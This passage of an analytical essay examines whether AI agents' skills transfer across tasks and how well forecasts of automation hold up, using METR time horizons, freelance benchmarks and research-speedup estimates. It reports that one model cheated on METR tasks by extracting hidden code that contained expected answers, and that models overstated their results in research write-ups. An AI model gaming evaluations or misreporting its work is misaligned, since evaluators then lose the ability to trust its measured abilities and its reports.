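| 7 | Skill is hard for people | Very little | Desktop chess programs arrived much as Hsu expected | Low |
| 8 | Human words for what the program does | Nothing in these cases | Neural networks | Moderate |

Hand-built knowledge comes first because there is reason to expect it to matter, apart from the count of cases. If people have to write down the knowledge for each new field, success in one field leaves nearly all the work for the next still to do. MYCIN's builders found this when they replaced its medical rules. A hand-built system is therefore a poor basis for forecasts about other skills, but a system that learns may be just as narrow, as AlphaZero and the image classifiers of 2016 were.

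Treating a job as one task ranks almost as high, although the evidence comes mainly from two occupations. Calculating firing tables was nearly the whole job for the people who did it, and machines replaced them. Radiologists do much besides interpret images, and hospitals were still short of them ten years after Hinton's warning. A forecaster can also check this feature in advance. The Vancouver study, which found that radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images, appeared three years before Hinton advised people to stop training them.

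A small, hand-picked demonstration would rank higher among these features if the translation case, in which Garvin chose both the sentences and the rules, were the only one. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were also a small demonstration, but its builders arranged it less carefully, so it is less clear how to interpret it. Testing a machine on examples chosen by someone else would be more informative than looking at the size of the demonstration.

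## How far the skills of current AI agents carry over to other tasks

Current AI models can do a far wider range of tasks than any of the earlier machines. Deep Blue played chess and R1 checked orders for VAX computers, but neither could do the other's task. By late 2026 a customer can ask a single AI model to write a program, translate a contract, explain a blood test and help prove a theorem, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks.

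Companies build such a model in stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code, and in doing so it learns facts, languages and ways of solving problems. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools.

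A model that can do many kinds of tasks may still transfer less between them than it seems to. It may do well at a task because it transferred something it learned from other tasks, or because its training included many examples of that task. If every skill came from its own examples, the model would be more like a collection of narrow systems. A company would then have to collect examples of each new kind of work before its models could do it, much as MYCIN's builders had to write new rules for each new field. This would matter less if collecting examples became cheap, because companies could then automate most work one kind at a time with hardly any transfer.

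### Whether test scores rise together

If ability transfers widely, a model that is better than others at one test should usually be better at the rest. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto checked this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using dozens of openly available language models and standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They tried to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible by giving each model a single number and multiplying it by a fixed weight for each test. That number accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and using three such numbers raised this to about 97%.

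Other studies found a similar but more complicated pattern. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) needed three factors to describe the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, found a strong general factor in newer models. It also found a weaker pattern in which some models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were good at long tasks with tools but relatively poor at mathematics and images.

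The scores rise together, but this could happen without any transfer between skills. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics because they are large and rich, not because swimming makes people better at athletics. Similarly, a company that spends more on training usually buys more data on every subject. Its model may then improve at both law and chemistry, even if nothing it learned about law helped with chemistry.

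Companies also prepare their models for widely used tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, examined more than fifty models on a test of academic knowledge and a test of school mathematics. Newer models beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing power. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same extra practice on similar questions, which means that much of the apparent improvement in general ability came from better preparation.

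The choice of tests also affects the result. Most tests in these studies are written questions with definite answers, so a model's general factor may partly measure its skill at answering such questions. A set that also included negotiating with an angry supplier, or noticing that a client had asked for the wrong thing, would probably produce a weaker factor.

An experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenter controls what the model learns. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, first compared more than twenty open models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while the version trained to imitate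 worked solutions often lost abilities it already had. The model was small by 2026 standards, but the result is encouraging for transfer because the leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It also suggests that the amount of transfer depends on how a company trains a model, so a single estimate of transfer for all AI would not mean much.

Even a perfectly general factor would not show how *much* better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming from any starting temperature, but no measure of AI ability works like this. Improving from 40% to 50% on a test may be much easier or much harder than improving from 80% to 90%.

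### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon was an attempt to find a more meaningful scale. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person a time *t*, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds 80% of the time when (*t*/*h*)^*b* is 1/4. With a *b* of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. With a *b* of 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 45 minutes. Headlines usually give the 50% figure, although few employers would keep somebody who failed at half of what they were asked to do.

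According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The doubling time in the title is for the whole period, and more recent models have improved faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR and was well informed, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had guessed the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March it had already reached about half that.

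METR has found it increasingly difficult to measure the newest models. METR (2026) acknowledged that its January 2026 set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do, which makes it hard to tell which of those models is best. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

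Outsiders have checked the statistics too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

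These results come from tasks chosen to represent software engineering and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other fields. In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were broadly similar to those for software, between 50 minutes and a few hours. Horizons for tasks that required an agent to look at a screen and click were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

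Even a hundredfold gap may not last long. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 40-fold in about 21 months and 100-fold in about 27. By that calculation, agents' skill at using graphical interfaces was roughly two years behind their skill at programming. Self-driving cars gave less reason for optimism, because METR estimated that their horizon doubled less than once a year.

### Messy tasks and human judges

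Real work is often messier than a test. METR's original 2025 study scored its tasks for messiness, using features such as whether a mistake was irreversible and whether the surroundings changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. Even the messiest tasks in the study were tidier than much office work, so it does not show whether agents are improving at the same rate on that work.

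Coding agents can also pass a test with work that people would not accept. Much of the testing of these agents uses SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. A change passes if the repaired program passes a set of automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that people who maintain such programs rejected about half of the passing changes they read, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. The rejected changes fixed the fault but would have made the program harder to maintain.

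In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The results were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier the models had been clearly below it. The two verdicts are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful.

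Figures from inside the companies suggest a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared agents' time horizons on tasks given to them by OpenAI and Google employees with the horizons expected from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

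The comparison is less direct than it sounds because Naam had no METR measurements for the models in question. He used estimates extrapolated from an index that combines many tests into one score. Employees may also give the models tasks that are impossible or badly explained, some of which a person would fail too. Naam answers this objection in an addendum.

Still, the length of a task seems to be a rather poor guide to whether an agent can do it. OpenAI estimates from internal figures that its agents finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If they managed 80% of 12-minute tasks and *b* were 1, they would finish only about 21% of three-hour tasks. They evidently fail at more short tasks and finish more long ones than one would expect.

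### Freelance projects

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index to test agents on complete projects instead of separate tasks. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects, worth $600 on average, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

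The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder reports 16.1%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is an increase from about 6 of 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months.

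This is some of the best evidence for wide transfer. People judge the results, the projects come from real clients, and much of the work is in fields where quality can't be tested automatically, so an agent that could only program would do very badly.

Part of the increase came from the stronger scaffolding the Center used to test Fable 5. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. An employer would still count this as progress, but it makes the gain from the model itself harder to judge. Companies may also have started training their models on similar projects. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team, which takes up much of the week in most offices.

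In about 400 assessments from 2025, the evaluators described roughly 46% of the first agents' results as poor in quality, 36% as incomplete, 18% as having technical faults such as unusable files, and 15% as inconsistent. Some had more than one fault. One agent delivered a few seconds of video when the client had asked for several minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one drawing to the next.

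People seldom make mistakes like these. A designer who can draw a convincing house can almost always draw that house again. The agents of late 2026 probably make fewer such errors, since they complete many more projects. But a client still doesn't know in advance which 41% of projects will turn out well, so someone has to check every project, as Bar-Hillel said about translations in 1960.

### Unevenness inside AI research

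Leading AI companies use their own agents more than almost anyone, and their research combines programming, mathematics and judgment about what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among two-to-four-hour tasks the company's researchers gave to agents, the share completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching measurements and reacting when something goes wrong, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026) put this gap in the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

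Agents are best known for writing code, but this ability does not transfer evenly even to other coding tasks. Code that serves models has to be very fast and work across many specialised processors, so a program can be correct and still be useless. The increase since March may understate agents' progress, because researchers probably give them harder tasks as they improve, which lowers the success rate.

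Agents have done worse when the task required a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

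The AI company Prime Intellect saw similar results in its own experiment, which cut agents off from the internet so that they could not use other people's solutions. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning solutions all resembled published ones. Models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. Most human researchers also combine known techniques most of the time, so requiring a fundamentally new method sets a high standard.

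In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They chose two questions that researchers had already worked on but had not published, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original researchers reviewed and rejected both. A second model with different scaffolding failed in the same ways. The study is part of CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and reviewers who had answered a question themselves may have been hard to please. But the study tested research judgment more directly than a programming test could.

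Some failures come from the test setup rather than the model. MINT Research also describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on an interactive version of the ARC puzzles. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions too. When researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

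Uneven agents can still be very useful to people who supply what the agents lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the estimate.

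METR has also begun to test judgment before models go on sale. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks over ten working days (METR, 2026). One was a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated, and another was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Five tasks cannot cover a whole field of research, but they show how far testing has moved from problems with a single right answer.

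### The older features in current agents

The table shows how the eight features from the earlier cases apply to the agents of 2025 and 2026, ordered by how useful each feature was for judging a forecast.

| Feature | In current agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge built by hand for one field | Absent | One model learns from data about nearly every field |
| Job equated with one task | Partly shared | Some tests use whole projects, but many readers extend software results to all office work |
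| Small demonstration chosen by the builders | Partly shared | Outsiders set large tests, but companies choose which successes to announce |
| Closed task with complete rules | Partly shared | Formal proofs have complete rules, but freelance projects do not |
| Success is easy to score | Shared | Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer |
| Forecaster gains from optimism | Partly shared | Companies sell the agents, while METR does not |
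| Skill is hard for people | Shared | Agents are best known for programming and mathematics |
| Human words for what the program does | Shared | "Agent", "reasoning" and "research intern" |

Hand-built knowledge in a system was the most useful warning that forecasts about its other skills would fail, and it is the one feature that current agents clearly lack. Its absence removes one reason to expect failure but gives no reason to expect success, since the image classifiers of 2016 lacked it too.

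Companies pay specialists to write practice tasks and marking standards for models learning to do legal or medical work. If each field needs a lot of this material, progress will depend on how fast companies can produce it, as it depended in the 1980s on how fast people could write rules. Practice tasks should be easier to produce than a complete set of rules, because the specialist only has to recognise good work, not explain how to do it.

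Ease of scoring matters more for these agents than its low place in the table suggests. Deep Blue's builders could have improved their machine without a clear winner in every game, though more slowly. But reinforcement learning needs some signal of success for every attempt, which is much easier to get for a proof than for a business plan. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, as one would expect if easy checking were driving it.

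Forecasters who treat a job as one task make an error that no change to the machine can correct. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph is based mostly on software engineering tasks.

### How much transfer there is

The main argument that ability transfers widely is that general models have improved quickly across a wide range of tasks. They overtook specialised translation engines, and models of the same kind have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Within about a year, the share of freelance projects they completed acceptably also rose from almost none to two in five. Practice on each separate task cannot easily explain all of this. Where agents are behind, they have often been behind by a year or two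 and improving at a similar rate, as with clicking on a screen in 2025 or designing tests in 2026, so they may succeed next year at a task they fail now.

General automation also doesn't strictly require skills to transfer widely. A company could train its models on bookkeeping, then on insurance claims, and so on until little work was left to automate. AlphaZero mastered its three games in a similar way, by training on each one separately.

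The sceptics' best evidence is that agents perform much worse on work that a computer can't check. Maintainers reject half of the agents' code that passes the tests, and OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one important kind of programming. Agents given a real research question did the engineering well but produced papers that experts in the subject rejected. They lack the ability to decide what is worth doing and notice when a result is wrong, which nearly every professional job requires. If this ability improves only slowly, agents may complete more and more separate tasks while people remain responsible for the work as a whole.

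The 59% of freelance projects at which Fable 5.2 fails may be harder than the 41% it can do, just as the last few ambiguous words in Bar-Hillel's Russian sentence were harder than the rest. But in October 2025, when agents failed at 97.5% of projects, the same argument would have led to a badly wrong forecast for the following year.

The evidence suggests that current agents transfer skills more than any earlier machine did, but it doesn't show how much of their range comes from transfer and how much from training on many kinds of work. As with the chess programs, the most informative tests would use a kind of work that no company had trained its models to do, and have people who do that work judge the results. The two unpublished research questions were close to such a test, and agents failed at both, but it would take many more to show how agents do on unfamiliar work in general.

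## Labour forecasts made from progress in coding and mathematics

In 2025 and 2026, several prominent people predicted that machines would soon do most office work. They based this on agents' success at programming and mathematics, without waiting for better tests of whether those skills transfer to other work. A few of the dates they gave have already passed.

### Amodei on code and on jobs

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

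These were same-skill forecasts, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own products and tools in May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experiments. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's coding agent made about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other companies' agents made some of the remaining changes, and some AI-written code leaves no record, but the total AI share was probably far below 90%. Amodei was therefore roughly right about Anthropic, if a little early, and wrong about programmers in general. His twelve-month forecast had not come true by March 2026, even at Anthropic.

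Amodei judged himself more generously in an early 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He described several stages between the two. AI might write all the code, then do 90% of a programmer's other tasks, such as testing and writing design documents, then do all of today's tasks while programmers moved on to new ones. He expected demand for programmers to fall by 90% only after that. He gave no date for the fall, but expected AI to do complete programming projects within one or two years.

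Hinton did not make this distinction between a skill and a job in 2016. But Amodei also told the news site Axios in May 2025, according to its summary, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Two months earlier he had used Simon's argument from comparative advantage to say that programmers would become more productive as long as AI could not do some small part of their work. He expected AI to take over those parts eventually, "in every industry".

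His labour forecast therefore depends on a forecast about other skills, which he had also made in March 2025. He said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that in two, three or "maybe four years" models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do "anything you can do on a computer".

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but many readers missed that their median dates were later.

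Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. By then their forecasts had moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

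Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts much more in the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to "automate all white-collar work" would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are about skills, like Simon's in 1960, although their definitions mention firing people and automating work.

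The table adds two well-known forecasts by other executives. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division.

| Forecast | Kind | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes "90 percent of the code" | Same-skill | September 2025 | Nearly right at Anthropic, wrong elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025: perhaps "essentially all of the code" | Same-skill | March 2026 | Failed |
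| Amodei, March 2025: "anything you can do on a computer" | Other-skill | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: AI far beyond people, most likely in 2027 | Other-skill | End of 2027 | Not yet due, measured progress slower than predicted |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone | Labour | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not true at the early date |
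| Altman, June 2025: systems that find "novel insights", probably in 2026 | Other-skill | End of 2026 | True in mathematics |
| Amodei, early 2026: complete programming projects | Same-skill | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Not yet due |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers | Other-skill | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: superhuman AI researcher | Other-skill | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
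| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: 35–65% chance of AI able to do all office work | Other-skill | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Too few of these forecasts have reached their final dates to show much about how reliable the forecasters are. None of the wider forecasts by Amodei or by Lifland and colleagues has done so.

### From one skill to all the others

Skill at chess never helped anyone build a better translation program, but a machine that is good at AI research might eventually improve at everything else too, because AI research produces better AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months.

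In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good had a version of this idea by 1959, when he expected a useful artificial brain by the late 1970s. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

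Good's 1965 argument starts with a machine that already has every skill, so it doesn't explain how machines would get from one skill to the rest. The current argument starts with AI research alone. It has five steps:

1. Agents learn to do most of the work of AI research.
2. This speeds up research as a whole, despite the parts that agents can't do faster.
3. The resulting AI speeds up research again, by enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find.
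4. The improvements extend to skills that have little to do with AI research, such as negotiating a contract.
5. Employers use the improved AI in place of people.

A forecast of general skill depends on the first four steps being right, and a labour forecast also depends on the fifth. If each step had an 80% chance of being right when the earlier steps were right, the chance that all five were right would be about 33%.

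### Can agents do AI research?

Agents have become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Before each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up a small AI training program. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was.

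In another project, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

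Anthropic also tested judgment by asking models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate model that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The models could often correct a researcher's mistakes, but they were still far from replacing a researcher who was choosing well. This fits the results of the Epoch AI and CRUX experiments, in which agents did the engineering but struggled to produce good ideas.

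### How much faster is research already?

In the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose coding takes a share *p* of the time needed for research and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then becomes

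1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, a relationship that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding took half the time and is now eight times as fast, research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would only double in speed.

Thomas Kwa of METR points out in a personal post that a strict bottleneck like this would also limit the amount of *code*. In this example, researchers who needed a fixed amount of other work for each page of code could at most double the amount of code they wrote. An eightfold increase means they have changed what they do. Anthropic says its staff now write exploratory tools and fix old problems they would once have left alone. That work has some value, but usually less than the work they would have done anyway.

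Asking researchers how much faster they work is not a reliable alternative. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had serious doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

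METR's October assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these problems by estimating how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reported that the pace of improvement had doubled on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

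This matters a great deal to the November forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest source of evidence. They took the doubled pace and METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If the pace were 1.4 times the old one, the same calculation would give about 1.3 (1.4^0.8), which would have been much less surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year.

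The case for the higher figure may be stronger than outsiders can see, since METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at this. An independent group with access to the company's records is a much better source than a chief executive with a financial interest in the company. Still, METR was very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

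### Whether the acceleration would continue and spread

Nobody has shown that AI progress would keep accelerating if AI did the research. Suppose it takes 12 months to double AI's research ability, and AI then does research twice as fast. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating until something such as a shortage of chips stops it. If each doubling requires 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

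METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of extrapolation, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the methods use the same recent figures from Anthropic and would all be wrong if those figures were misleading.

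The argument also depends on the improvements reaching other skills. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, where transfer matters least. Amodei told Patel that he already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that a computer can check to those it can't, but that his one remaining doubt about the long run concerned tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. A superhuman AI researcher might solve this by inventing a method that learns from far fewer examples. That is quite possible, and it is the main reason the argument deserves more attention than the old inference from chess, but nobody has invented such a method.

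### The case for slow adoption

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers must invent a method, then companies must turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

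Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against inferring too much from test results. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's daily work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, they expected regulation and caution to slow adoption further. They doubted that more research automatically meant faster progress, since the number of AI papers had been doubling in under two years without a clear matching increase in important ideas.

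The economist Daron Acemoglu quantified a similar view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and another that companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. He estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%, so total productivity would rise by only 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.7%, over the decade.

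Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, but his inputs are already old. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision and the cost savings from early trials of chatbots, so the calculation can't show what agents that finish whole projects will do. A forecaster who expects general automation would use much larger numbers.

Other economists, including Charles Jones of Stanford, emphasise that an economy's output depends on its weakest links. This is Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy. If AI makes legal drafting free but a court can hear only so many cases, clients won't get their verdicts much sooner. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and the company writes that even a very intelligent machine can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting.

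Amodei expects adoption to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in the first weeks of 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. Large companies still took months longer than individual programmers to adopt the same product, because of legal reviews and security permissions.

Patel was unconvinced by the excuse that companies are slow to adopt new technology. An AI agent can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer can copy an agent that works well, so he argued that agents should be easier to bring into a company than new employees, yet companies hire people all the time. If agents really could do the same work, companies would be adopting them much faster, so slow adoption may be evidence that the agents still lack something.

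A company that builds AI also doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against forecasts of mass unemployment by 2030 but much weaker against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another member of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it could do everything people can, and they mainly disagree about whether such AI is close.

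### Trials with programmers

If agents were about to replace programmers, they should already be saving programmers a great deal of time. Early trials suggested that even simple tools saved a lot. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, 95 programmers had to write a small web server, and those with GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code, finished 56% faster. Cui and colleagues later combined trials with 4,867 programmers at three companies and found that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, with a wide margin of error.

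METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's.

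The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

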